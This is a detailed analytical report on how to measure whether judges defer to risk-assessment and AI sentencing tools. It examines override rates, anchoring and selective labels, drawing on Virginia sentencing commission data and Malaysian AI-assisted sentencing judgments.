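Predictions are harder to check. If a tool gives a man a 30% chance of reoffending and he reoffends, that doesn't prove the tool wrong, because three in ten people with that score would be expected to reoffend if the tool is right. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar view of accuracy in law. Under its guidance *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, a prediction is not inaccurate personal data if the organisation intends it as a score and not as a statement of fact. A calibration test could show that a tool's probabilities are off, but not which individual recommendations the judge should have rejected.

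Two judges can correctly estimate that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and still disagree about whether to imprison him. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as accepting more needless imprisonment to release fewer people who will offend, and lenient judges as making the opposite trade-off. Nothing the defendant does later could show which judge was right, and neither has yet considered what he deserves.

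A court could instead ask a panel of experienced judges to sentence the same case and count a recommendation as wrong if it fell outside the range of their sentences. This would catch absurd recommendations but few others, because judges differ so much over sentencing. It would also miss any error that the whole panel shared.

### People whose outcomes nobody can observe

Even if a court judges recommendations only by whether people reoffend, it will lack the most important data. When a tool recommends probation and the judge imposes two years in prison, nobody finds out whether the offender would have reoffended on probation. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

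Mistaken overrides are easier to detect when they are lenient than when they are harsh. An offender given a lighter sentence than the tool recommended may be back in court within months, but if the judge imposes a harsher one, no one can observe whether the offender would have reoffended under the recommended sentence. A list of overrides that "went wrong" will therefore consist mostly of lenient ones, regardless of how good or bad the harsh ones were.

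In their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out a weakness in this kind of assumption. If judges imprison the people who look most dangerous for reasons the score leaves out, the people they release with the same score were already less likely to reoffend, so the assumed rate is too low.

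Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges in their study of New York bail. Because courts had assigned cases to judges at random, the researchers could use the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants. They had no such comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them they could only try a range of assumptions.

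Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised comparison can reveal whether judges make fewer mistakes with AI advice or without it, even though nobody can count the mistakes in either case. In an invented bail example, researchers divide 2,000 defendants at random into two groups of 1,000, and judges see the advice for only one group. Nobody knows how many defendants in each group would stay out of trouble if released, but random division makes that number, N, about the same in both.

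| Invented example | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, stayed out of trouble | 560 | 590 |
| Released, got into trouble (mistaken release) | 140 | 130 |
| Detained, would have stayed out of trouble (mistaken detention) | N − 560 | N − 590 |
| Total mistakes | N − 420 | N − 460 |

The judges with advice made 40 fewer mistakes, whatever N is. The method also works if a court gives one kind of mistake more weight than the other. It requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so the comparison could be invalid if a judge tells a defendant that the computer predicts they will reoffend. At sentencing, the omitted payoff problem would remain, since the method scores judges only on preventing crime.

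### Influence that an override hides

Anchoring can draw a judge part of the way towards a recommended number of months, and a simple fraction measures how far. Say a judge is inclined to impose 6 months, sees a recommendation of 10, and imposes 9. Her sentence moved 3 of the 4 months that separated her from the tool:

(9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 75%

Suppose a numerical recommendation led judges to add three months to the sentence in each of 1,000 cases, but no sentence would have matched the recommendation with or without the advice. The override rate would be 100%, which would make the judges look independent, and the advice would have no net effect on how often they matched it. Yet every defendant would serve three extra months. For numerical recommendations, researchers therefore need to compare sentence lengths with and without the advice, as experiments on anchoring do, as well as count matches.

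Advice can also change which factors a judge emphasizes. Green cites simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions in which risk assessments led judges, law students and laypeople to weigh risk more heavily relative to other considerations. A judge affected this way could reject the tool's figure and still hand down a sentence based more on risk and less on blame than the one she would otherwise have chosen.

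### What moves the rate when judges stay the same

An override rate can change even when judges sentence exactly as before. The simplest cause is a change in the width of the recommended range. Ten judges who ignore the tool might give the same burglar sentences of 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 15 months. If the tool recommends 8 to 12 months, five of those sentences fall outside the range and the override rate is 50%. If it recommends 6 to 14 months, only one does and the rate is 10%.

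Easy cases also lower the override rate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial of a risk assessment tool at bail hearings in Wisconsin, where about three quarters of the decisions were to release the defendant without requiring a cash deposit. When one outcome is that common, a tool can match judges often just by recommending it often. Suppose a tool recommends probation in 90% of cases and judges, without looking at it, also give probation in 90%. If the recommendations and the sentences are unrelated, they will still match in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A court's override rate may therefore fall simply because the court extends its tool from burglary to shoplifting.

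An override rate also depends on who chooses the cases it covers. A judge might consult the tool in only 200 of her 1,000 cases, when she is unsure, and follow it in 190. Her override rate is 5%, although the tool played no part in 800 of her sentences. Another judge might decide on a sentence first, then run the tool for support and record the result only when it agrees with him. His override rate would be zero. Readers of an override rate need to know how many cases have no recorded recommendation and why.

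Finally, the override rate depends on what counts as a departure. If a tool recommends 12 months in prison and the judge imposes 12 months suspended, a clerk who compares only the lengths will record a match, but one who compares prison with liberty will record an override. If clerks count only departures for which the judge filed written reasons, they will count every unexplained departure as agreement. Requiring judges to explain departures but not agreement can also encourage them to follow the tool, because doing so means less writing.

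### Tests that would separate the two

The most direct way to measure how often judges would agree with the advice on their own is to withhold it in a comparison group of cases. Someone must still calculate the recommendation in those cases so that it can be compared with the judge's decision. Imai and colleagues explain that in the Wisconsin trial, court employees calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's bail decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

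This design measures the average effect but can't identify the cases in which a judge changed her mind. It may also understate the effect, because a judge who sees the tool's output in half her cases could learn what it usually recommends and apply the same pattern in the other half.

Recording the judge's own view before she sees the advice would show whether she already agreed with it or changed her mind. Where the right answer is known, it also allows a much stronger test. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a measure of how often people switch to the advice when their first decision was wrong and the advice was right. Its counterpart measures how often they keep their first decision when it was right and the advice was wrong. A judge who defers will do well on the first measure and badly on the second, a stubborn judge will do the opposite,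 and only a judge who can tell good advice from bad will do well on both.

Writing down a first view changes how people respond to AI advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it, though they preferred designs that didn't require this. Results from a court that tests its judges this way may therefore make judges elsewhere look more independent than they are. The finding is also a reason for courts to adopt the procedure permanently, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the known remedies for automation bias.

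A court can also plant known errors in test cases. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests something similar for organisations that use AI. It describes "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Courts could hardly do this to a real defendant, but they could use closed files in training. For example, they could give judges 40 files, 10 of which had recommendations based on someone else's criminal record. Nobody would have to agree on the correct sentence to identify these errors. The 30 sound recommendations would expose judges who reject everything, and a second group of judges, sentencing from the same files without recommendations, would show how many mistakes were due to the tool. Judges who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do on a crowded court day,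 so a good score would show that they can find errors but not that they usually do, and a bad score would be more worrying.

Courts that do none of this can still use their ordinary records, though these offer weaker evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations require reasons for agreement as well as disagreement and audit a sample of agreements. The ICO also wants organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. Under its guidance, routine agreement counts against reviewers only if they cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the output. This test is fairer than a quota of overrides, but a judge can write convincing reasons for a sentence she took straight from the tool.

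Signs of effort can also mislead. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. Similarly, if a log shows that a judge spent twenty minutes on a file, we still can't tell whether she checked the part that was wrong.

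## What official reports say about departures

Virginia comes closest to publishing an override rate for a sentencing tool. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* covers 4,225 drug, fraud and larceny offenders for whom the Commission received a risk assessment form in the year to June 2025. The tool recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison term for 49% of them. Judges gave an alternative to 49.3% of those recommended for one and overrode the recommendation for the other 50.7%, or roughly 1,050 cases.

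This record covers only one points checklist in one American state, so it is not a general override rate for AI in sentencing. Pennsylvania's rules for its own tool and Malaysia's description of its system to the United Nations don't give a general rate either.

The Commission's figures have barely moved in four years:

| Fiscal year | Eligible offenders with a form | Tool recommended an alternative | Of those, judge gave one | Override rate |
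|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,336 | 52.8% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| 2023 | 3,805 | 51% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 2024 | 3,942 | 52% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 2025 | 4,225 | 49% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

A steady rate near 50% doesn't show whether the tool affects judges' decisions. To find out, Virginia would also need to know how often judges choose an alternative for similar offenders when there is no form in the file.

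In its *2024 Annual Report*, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission estimated that nobody had completed the form in about 24% of the cases where it may have applied, up from about 10% a year earlier. If the 3,942 forms it received were the other 76%, roughly 1,200 were missing. Cases without forms make a poor comparison group because, as the Commission explained in 2022, the defendant in many of them had already agreed to a specific sentence in a plea deal.

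The override rate also excludes cases without forms. If officials tend to skip the form when a prison term is already settled, the published rate understates how often low-risk offenders go to prison. In its account of the tool for fiscal 2025, the Commission gave no figure for missing forms.

Whether judges follow too few of the tool's recommendations depends on the goal. In fiscal 2025, 24.3% of assessed offenders received an alternative that the tool had recommended, almost exactly the 25% that Virginia's legislature had wanted to divert. But the tool now recommends alternatives for about twice that share, and judges turn down half of its recommendations. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues focused instead on people the tool rated low-risk. They found that many weren't getting alternatives such as substance abuse treatment, according to AP's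 *Reports* (2018).

### What counts as agreement

For the same 4,225 offenders, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission also reports that judges concurred with the state's sentencing guidelines in 88.4% of cases. Taken alone, that figure implies an override rate of 11.6%. Part of the gap arises because the 88.4% includes the offenders for whom the tool recommended no alternative.

The rest comes from the Commission's definition of concurrence. When the tool recommends an alternative, the Commission counts a judge as concurring if she imposes either an alternative or a jail or prison term within the ordinary guidelines range. Suppose the guidelines recommend one to two years in prison for a drug offence and the tool recommends an alternative. A judge who orders probation is counted as concurring, and so is a judge who orders eighteen months in prison, even though the second judge has overridden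 the tool.

Virginia's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lists time in a local jail among the alternative sanctions, although the Commission describes the tool's goal as diverting low-risk offenders to something other than prison or jail. On the Commission's chart for fiscal 2025, 33% of the offenders who received a recommended alternative got less than 12 months in jail where the guidelines had called for prison. That may be a real concession to someone who was facing three years. But if judges follow the tool only when they keep the person out of custody, they did so for at most a third of the people it recommended for an alternative, and the override rate rises to about 67%.

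Definitions matter just as much for the guidelines as a whole. These are also a kind of formula, in which officials fill in a worksheet and its scores produce a recommended range. Judges concurred with the guidelines in 81.4% of the 17,867 felony cases the Commission analysed for fiscal 2025. That total excludes 963 worksheets with errors or omissions and 4,267 cases in which the court had deferred its decision.

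A sentence outside the recommended range can still count as concurrence. The Commission allows about 5% for rounding, so a two-year sentence concurs with a range that ends at one year and eleven months. It also generally counts a sentence of time already served in jail as concurrence, whether the guidelines called for a short jail term or probation. A stricter comparison of only the type of sentence shows less agreement. Of the offenders recommended for probation without custody, 71.6% received it, 23.4% got a short jail term, and 5% got more than six months.

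A rule from July 2021 makes a bigger difference. If the judge finds that the defendant gave substantial assistance, accepted responsibility or expressed remorse, the bottom of the range drops to zero if it was three years or less and is halved if it was more. Judges applied the rule in 17.8% of fiscal 2025 cases. In just over half of those, the sentence counted as concurrence instead of a lenient departure because of the rule. Without it, the departure rate for the same sentences would have been about 28% instead of 18.6%.

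The ranges are also wide. When the guidelines recommended more than six months and the judge stayed within the range, 7% of sentences fell exactly on the midpoint, 76% fell below it and 17% fell above it. If the Commission had recommended the midpoint as a single figure, 93% of these sentences would have been overrides.

One year of Virginia sentences can therefore yield very different override rates:

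| What counts as an override, fiscal 2025 | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence outside the guidelines, eligible nonviolent offenders | 4,225 | 11.6% |
| A sentence outside the guidelines, all felonies analysed | 17,867 | 18.6% |
| The same, without the 2021 rule on assistance and remorse | 17,867 | About 28% (estimate) |
| No alternative where the tool recommended one | About 2,070 | 50.7% |
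| No alternative, or jail in place of prison | About 2,070 | About 67% (estimate) |

Concurrence can also rise without judges changing how they sentence. In fiscal 2024 Virginia's robbery guidelines covered only carjacking, and judges concurred in 54% of cases. A year later the guidelines covered other robberies again. The Commission puts the new rate at 83% in its text and 73.5% in its table, which has only 34 cases. It says the increase suggests that the guidelines now fit judges' sentencing better. If so, concurrence rose because the recommendations changed, but it would also rise if judges deferred to the recommendations more.

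### Which way judges depart

Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders recommends only leniency, so a judge who refuses a recommended alternative is always harsher than the tool. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's account of the tool gives no figure for how often judges grant an alternative to someone the tool did not recommend.

Its other figures give rough bounds on how often offenders with and without a recommendation got a sentence in the ordinary guidelines range. Judges refused the tool's recommendation for about 25% of the 4,225 offenders. In total, 64.1% of offenders got an ordinary-range sentence, so at least 39% must have got one without a recommendation from the tool. Offenders without a recommendation were 51% of the total, so at least three-quarters of them got an ordinary-range sentence, compared with at most about half of those the tool recommended. Judges clearly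 treated the two groups differently, but they might have done so without the tool, because a short record counts in favor of probation in a judge's own assessment as well as on a checklist.

Virginia's tool for sex offenders works in the opposite direction, by raising the top of the guidelines range for people with high scores. In fiscal 2025 it did so for 133 people convicted of sexual assault, rape and related offences. Judges used the added part of the range for only 8 of them. They went above the raised limit for 10, stayed in the ordinary range for 93 and went below it for 22. These counts are converted from percentages in the Commission's tables.

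So a high score seldom led to a sentence outside the ordinary range. This is some evidence against the concern that high scores raise sentences, though a judge could still have moved from the bottom of the ordinary range to the top because of the score. The Commission counts all 93 ordinary-range sentences as concurrence, but these could easily include sentences from judges who never looked at the score.

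Across all felonies, departures were almost evenly balanced, with 9.6% of sentences below the guidelines and 9.0% above. The Commission takes this balance as a sign that its recommendations still reflect acceptable sentences for typical cases. That is weak evidence, because the balance would be the same if judges disagreed sharply with the guidelines but half wanted longer sentences and half wanted shorter ones.

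The direction of departures is more informative where the law has raised the recommended sentences. For offenders with a current or past conviction for violence, Virginia's guidelines recommend terms up to six times as long as similar offenders used to serve. Judges concurred in 77% of these cases and 83% of the others. Of the departures from the increased recommendations, 69% were downward. The imbalance was largest for people whose current offence was nonviolent but who had an earlier conviction for a violent felony with a maximum sentence of 40 years or more. Judges sentenced 20.8% of them below the range and 2.2% above it.

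That pattern would not appear if courts accepted whatever number the worksheet produced. It suggests that some judges rejected recommendations they thought too severe, although most still complied. But these increases come from a statute, and judges may be more willing to reject them than a statistical estimate of risk.

### The reasons judges give

Judges who depart from Virginia's guidelines must give a written reason. In fiscal 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission listed accepting a plea agreement first among the common reasons for sentencing below the range, and first among those for sentencing above it. Since most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, many departures may be bargains that a judge approved rather than the judge's own idea. The same may be true of many sentences that the Commission counts as following the guidelines.

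Any figure for how often Chinese courts adopt prosecutors' sentencing recommendations would measure agreement with prosecutors. It could measure agreement with software only if software had produced the recommendations, and even then a judge might be deferring to the prosecutor who signed them.

Virginia's judges also cited progress in rehabilitation and the victim's wishes when they sentenced below the recommended range. When they went above it, they cited the facts of the offence, the injury to the victim and the offender's record. A judge who cites the victim's injury is relying on something a reoffending score isn't meant to measure. A judge who goes above the range because of the offender's record may be counting it twice, since the guidelines already raise the recommendation for violent records.

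The Commission could not identify a reason for 337 of 1,677 sentences below the range (20%) or for 284 of 1,924 above it (15%). The same report elsewhere gives those totals as 1,714 and 1,612, so small year-to-year changes in the Commission's figures deserve little weight.

A larger gap concerns the risk assessment tool. Virginia requires a judge to give a reason for going even a few months over the guidelines range. But a judge who refuses the tool's recommended alternative and imposes a prison term within the ordinary range has concurred by the Commission's definition, and doesn't have to explain why. At least half of the roughly 1,050 refusals in fiscal 2025 must have been of this kind, even if every sentence outside the guidelines was in a case where the judge had refused an alternative.

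Some judges may have thought that giving an alternative sentence recommended by the tool counted as a departure from the guidelines. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report* reports that the Commission proposed telling judges on the guidelines' cover sheet that giving a recommended alternative "is not considered a departure from the guidelines". A judge who didn't know this would have thought that diverting the offender required a written justification and that prison did not, which could explain some overrides.

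### Differences between courts

In fiscal 2025, concurrence with the guidelines across Virginia's 31 judicial circuits ranged from 63.3% in the Arlington area to 89.7% around Radford. Arlington's figure comes from only 120 cases, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain why it is so far below the statewide rate of 81.4%. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission suggests that circuits may differ because some places have unusual cases and community programmes are not equally available.

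An override of the risk tool can reflect a shortage of programmes rather than disagreement with the tool. A judge may agree that a defendant belongs in drug treatment and still send him to jail because the nearest programme is full or there is none in the area. The record will show that she rejected the recommendation. A better tool, or more training in using it, would not change the sentence.

The Commission breaks down the tool's results by offence. Judges gave a recommended alternative to 34.0% of eligible fraud offenders, 25.1% of drug offenders and 15.8% of larceny offenders. The Commission says this is mainly because the tool recommends alternatives less often for larceny offenders, whom earlier studies found the most likely of the three groups to reoffend. The lower larceny figure therefore doesn't mean that judges trust the tool less in theft cases.

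Figures for a whole circuit can also hide differences between judges. If one judge accepted nearly every recommendation and another accepted almost none, their combined rate would look moderate. The Virginia General Assembly's *Bill Text* (2020) would have required the Commission to count the offenders who qualified for the tool during each judge's term, but the bill failed.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* include the facts that made each offender eligible for the tool, the factors it scored and its recommendation. An outside researcher who distrusts the official definition of concurrence can therefore use the individual recommendations to apply a different one.

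### What happens after the sentence

The Commission's concurrence figures cover only sentencing. They don't show how many of the people whom judges diverted later reoffended, so they can't show whether judges who refused an alternative had spotted a danger that the tool missed.

Virginia publishes much more about bail. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's Pretrial Data Project combines records from several agencies. Its latest study covers 72,439 adults who faced a bail decision in 2023 and follows each for at least 15 months. By law, the Commission must publish the data without names and provide an online dashboard.

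The project also avoids the problem of missing forms, because staff use computerized records to calculate a Public Safety Assessment score for every defendant in the study, whether or not anyone filled in an assessment at the time. Comparing these scores with bail decisions would not give an override rate, because staff calculate them for research. It would come closer to measuring unaided agreement, the figure Virginia lacks at sentencing, although some officials who set bail may have seen a score from another tool.

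The Commission could try the same approach with its sentencing tool by scoring the cases that have no form and following offenders after release. It could then check whether the offenders judges diverted reoffended about as often as their scores predicted, though it would still not learn how people in prison would have behaved on probation.

### Pennsylvania and Malaysia

In Pennsylvania, an override would mean something different. Except in drink-driving cases, the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* have required courts since July 2020 to use the state's tool to identify cases in which the judge should have more information before choosing a sentence. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *risk assessment* page adds that the tool can indicate when a pre-sentence report is needed and help identify candidates for an alternative sentence.

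A Pennsylvania judge follows the recommendation to seek more information by ordering the extra report, whatever sentence she then imposes, and overrides it by sentencing without the report. An official count of how often judges got the extra information wouldn't show whether they read it, but it would reveal more about oversight than Virginia's override rate does, because following this recommendation means examining the case more closely.

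The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *reports and publications* include a revalidation of the tool. A revalidation compares a tool's predictions with what offenders later did, and does not measure how judges use those predictions.

Malaysia told the UN human rights office that its AI Sentencing System is a "non-binding guideline for judges", according to the Blavatnik School of Government. This means magistrates may depart from its recommendations, but it is a poor guide to how often they do. Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary in every circuit, yet judges depart from them more than three times as often in Arlington as in Radford.

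To publish an override rate, the Malaysian courts would need the recommended sentence and the sentence imposed in every case where a magistrate used the system. They may already have both, since they integrated the system into their electronic case files. They would also have to decide whether a fine within the suggested range counts as agreement if the magistrate adds a jail term, and whether to compare the recommendation with the magistrate's original sentence or the sentence after any appeal.

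## Malaysian judgments that state what the AI recommended

A few Malaysian judgments already state both the tool's recommendation and the court's sentence. As of July 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government listed three. The table adds a fourth case, which a newspaper reported from the same courtroom on the same day as the first.

| Case | Offence | Tool recommended | Court imposed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
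| *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, 2020 | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Sentence reduced, no reasons |
| Second defendant, same day | Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | Unclear |
| *Public Prosecutor v Adrian Kheung Peng Yin*, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit*, 2025 | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Sentence upheld |

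### The first day in court

On 19 February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, consulted the tool before sentencing two men who, according to SoyaCincau (2020), had pleaded guilty. The tool recommended ten months in prison for one of them, Denis Modili. She gave him twelve to send, in the words of her judgment, "a clear message to the offenders out there" and to would-be offenders.

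That is a reason for punishing drug possession in general more heavily than courts in Sabah and Sarawak had in the past. A judge is entitled to think past sentences were too low, but this reason doesn't identify anything about Denis that the tool had missed. The New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) mentions one fact that might have justified a longer term: he was already serving eight months for another drug offence. The tool may already have taken that into account.

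The magistrate ordered the two terms to run at the same time, so her departure may have mattered more than it seems. If Denis had only just begun the eight-month term, a ten-month sentence would have added two months to his time in prison, and a twelve-month sentence would have added four.

The High Court later reduced his sentence. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022) reports that the court gave no reason. Neither that paper nor the Blavatnik School of Government gives the new sentence. A reduction to ten months would have restored the tool's recommendation, while a shorter sentence would have overridden the tool by being more lenient.

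The Sun Malaysia's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge* reports that in 2025 Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, a former Federal Court judge, cited a Sabah case with the same figures to show that human judgment must prevail. If he meant Denis's case, it is an awkward example, because a higher court later changed the magistrate's sentence. Her twelve-month sentence also doesn't prove that she decided independently of the tool, since she might have given eighteen months without it.

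The second defendant, aged 26, had sixteen times as much methamphetamine as Denis, but the tool recommended a sentence a month shorter. Differences in age, work or criminal record could explain this. Across the three drug cases in the table, the recommended sentence doesn't rise with the weight of the drugs. This fits the Chief Judge's list of inputs, which doesn't include weight, but three cases are too few to settle which list is right.

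David Wong, then Chief Judge, sat in court that day and held a press conference afterwards. The magistrate was using a new tool for the first time in front of the head of her court and probably took unusual care, so neither sentence is a good guide to what happens in routine cases.

### A larger fine and a matching sentence

The clearest departure from the tool's recommendation is the Kuala Lumpur assault case, in which the magistrates' court fined Adrian Kheung RM1,800, 80% above the top of the proposed range. The Blavatnik School of Government gives no reason for the increase. The magistrate may have thought this assault was worse than most, or that sentencing patterns from Borneo were a poor guide to fines in the capital. A court that wanted to improve the tool would need to know which, because only the second reason would be a judgment about the tool rather than the defendant.

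In *Sukerdi*, the magistrate imposed the ten-month sentence that the tool recommended. The defendant appealed to the High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, partly arguing that the AI-recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court upheld it, finding that the magistrate had "correctly applied the relevant principles of sentencing" and had considered everything relevant.

This finding concerns the reasoning the magistrate recorded. He could have recorded the same reasoning if he had first adopted the AI's ten-month recommendation and then written out the principles. In the passage the Blavatnik School of Government quotes, the High Court does not discuss whether ten months was a sound recommendation for 0.07 grams.

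### How often judges followed the tool

The sentence matched the AI's recommendation in two of the four cases and the judge overrode it in the other two, but the cases are too selectively reported to establish an override rate. The Blavatnik School of Government's list covers only cases in which judges disclosed that they had used AI, so it would miss a magistrate who copied the tool's figure without mentioning it. Lawyers and journalists also have more reason to notice a first use, a contested recommendation or an appeal than a routine guilty plea.

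The only broader figure comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a think tank that examined the system in 2020. The institute found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the AI's recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed, all of which involved rape or drug possession, according to *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022), a Thomson Reuters Foundation report. If "followed" means that the judge imposed exactly the recommended sentence, judges overrode the AI in about two-thirds of those cases.

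Chandran doesn't say how many cases the institute examined, and the precision of the estimate depends heavily on that number. If judges followed the tool in 3 of 9 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 7% to 70%. If they followed it in 30 of 90, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 44%. The count is probably also early. If it comes from the institute's 2020 report, it covers less than eleven months of use, when magistrates were still getting used to the tool.

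Chandran doesn't say what counted as following a recommendation, either. Denis's twelve months would be an override if the institute required an exact match, but agreement if it allowed a margin of 20%. An exact match would be a demanding standard, because a Malaysian magistrate would have had to choose the same number of months. Virginia's judges had only to choose the recommended type of sentence, and they followed about half of their tool's recommendations for an alternative punishment.

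A match rate of one third could therefore still reflect quite a strong influence. If magistrates working without the tool would have chosen the exact sentence it recommended in only 15% of cases, the advice more than doubled the number of matches. Nobody has published the match rate without the tool for Malaysia.

The combined rate may also hide a difference between offences. Liew reports that the courts used the tool for drug possession in Sabah and for rape and sexual assault in Sarawak. If judges followed it in 30 of 60 drug cases and in none of 30 rape cases, the overall share would still be a third, but the risk of deference would be almost entirely in drug cases.

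Judges' reasons for departing from the recommendation are more informative than how often they depart. Chandran reports that some judges went below the recommendation because of mitigating factors, while others went above it because it would not be a "strong enough deterrent". The information that a judge has and the tool lacks is most likely to be about mitigating factors. The tool can also record the factors it does include too crudely. Sanghvi and colleagues point out that it records a rape victim's psychological distress only as "yes" or "no", so the judge has to allow for its severity. The deterrence reason is weaker evidence that the judge considered the particular case, since a judge could give it for almost any drug offender without reading the file.

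### The lawyers' objections and the judiciary's reply

Hamid Ismail, who defended both men on the first day, objected to the tool before the magistrate used it on Denis. He accepted that she could choose whether to use it, but said he feared it "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing". She replied that it would help her decide, using data based on the arguments of both sides. Two years later he told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may "accept it without question".

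The judiciary says the AI's recommendations do not bind judges. Abang Iskandar, who followed Wong as Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told Liew that judges can reject the recommendations and that their discretion "has never been compromised". Sanghvi and colleagues also write that the tool has not undermined judges' discretion, but they are repeating his assurance, citing Liew's interview with him.

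The cases count against Ismail's stronger claim, at least as a description of magistrates in general. Kakayun went above the recommendation on the first day, the Kuala Lumpur court went far above it, and judges in the Khazanah analysis departed from it in most cases. But Ismail was talking about young magistrates, and this evidence doesn't distinguish them from experienced ones. The Blavatnik School of Government found no mandatory or systematic AI training for Malaysian courts as of July 2026, so a new magistrate has little help in deciding how much weight to give a recommendation. Research on magistrates' views is only beginning. In 2025 the University of Sydney quoted Professor Azrini Wahidin, who is studying the subject, as saying there was a "significant gap" in what is known about practitioners' views.

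Ismail's own example is also uncertain. Chandran writes that Ismail appealed against the sentence of a client for whom the judge had followed the tool. That description doesn't fit Denis, who got two months more than the tool recommended. It would fit the 26-year-old, but the appeal that Sanghvi and colleagues cite is Denis's. Either Ismail appealed for both men or Chandran's article confuses them. If the client was Denis, the magistrate added the last two months of his original sentence by departing from the tool's recommendation.

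Ismail's earlier objection holds up better. Calling the recommendation "not binding" does not answer it, because he had already granted that the magistrate had a choice. He feared that seeing the figure would change her thinking, and anchoring can do that even when a judge departs from the recommendation. In both departures in the table, the court was harsher than the tool, so following the tool would have helped the defendant, but nobody knows whether seeing its recommendation made either sentence lighter.

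Ismail also argued that the court "should confine its mind to materials available in the court". Supporters of the system told The Vibes that it merely informs the court of sentencing trends, as prosecutors already do. The comparison is only partly right, because the defence can read an earlier case that a prosecutor cites and explain why this client is different, but can't do that with a figure computed from unnamed cases.

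The two sides also disagree about consultation. Sanghvi and colleagues, citing the Khazanah study, write that Sabah and Sarawak consulted lawyers regularly, while Ismail told Chandran that no proper consultation took place. On the peninsula, the Bar Council complained that it received no guidelines and had no chance to gather criminal lawyers' views before the Kuala Lumpur trial began. It is hard for lawyers to challenge a recommendation if they don't know how it was produced.

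The tool could also affect a case before the magistrate decides anything. Wong said that defendants would be able to change their plea after learning what sentence the tool suggested. An override count would not include a defendant who withdrew a guilty plea because of that suggestion.

### What an appeal can correct

When a judgment states the AI's recommendation, the defence can challenge it specifically. If the magistrate's clerk entered an earlier conviction that belonged to someone else, and the judgment gives the tool's figure and the facts behind it, the lawyer can point to the mistake and ask the High Court to sentence again without it. Lawyers can also compare published recommendations across cases. A lawyer in Sukerdi's position could ask why the tool proposed ten months for 0.07 grams when it had proposed nine for 0.16 grams, and make the prosecution identify a difference between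 the two men that justified the longer sentence.

If the record does not state what the AI recommended, the High Court can still shorten a sentence that is too long by ordinary standards. But if a wrong entry raises a sentence from eight months to ten, the sentence may still look normal, and neither the defendant nor the High Court would have reason to suspect the software. Even if the High Court did reduce the sentence, it would not have found the cause, and the same fault could affect the next defendant.

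Stating the recommended sentence has limits too. A figure such as "ten months" doesn't show which facts produced it, and the model was still confidential in 2021. The recommendation may also anchor an appeal judge who reads it. Appeals help only the defendants who bring them, and Ismail told Chandran that many lawyers would not mount a challenge.

Magistrates also learn from appeals what higher courts will accept, so the missing reasons in Denis's case are a loss. Ismail had called the use of AI unconstitutional, and Wong had said that only a test in court could settle the question, but a reduction without reasons could not settle it. Magistrates also had to guess whether twelve months was too long for 0.01 grams or whether the mistake was to exceed the tool's recommendation. In the two appeals with known results, the High Court reduced a sentence that departed from the recommendation and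 upheld one that matched it. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and the High Court may have had good reasons for both decisions. But a cautious magistrate who knew only those results could conclude that the recommended sentence is the safest, even though the law leaves her free to choose another.

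## What court records show about judges who receive risk scores

Malaysia's published judgments describe only a handful of sentences, while Virginia's sentencing commission keeps a record of every felony sentence in the state. Stevenson and Doleac used tens of thousands of Virginia's records to estimate how the tool's advice changed judges' sentences. The official reports don't include such an estimate. Stevenson and Doleac call their study the first evaluation of how risk assessment at sentencing affects outcomes compared with judges working alone. Most of the figures below come from their 2019 working paper. Their 2024 journal version reaches the same broad conclusions.

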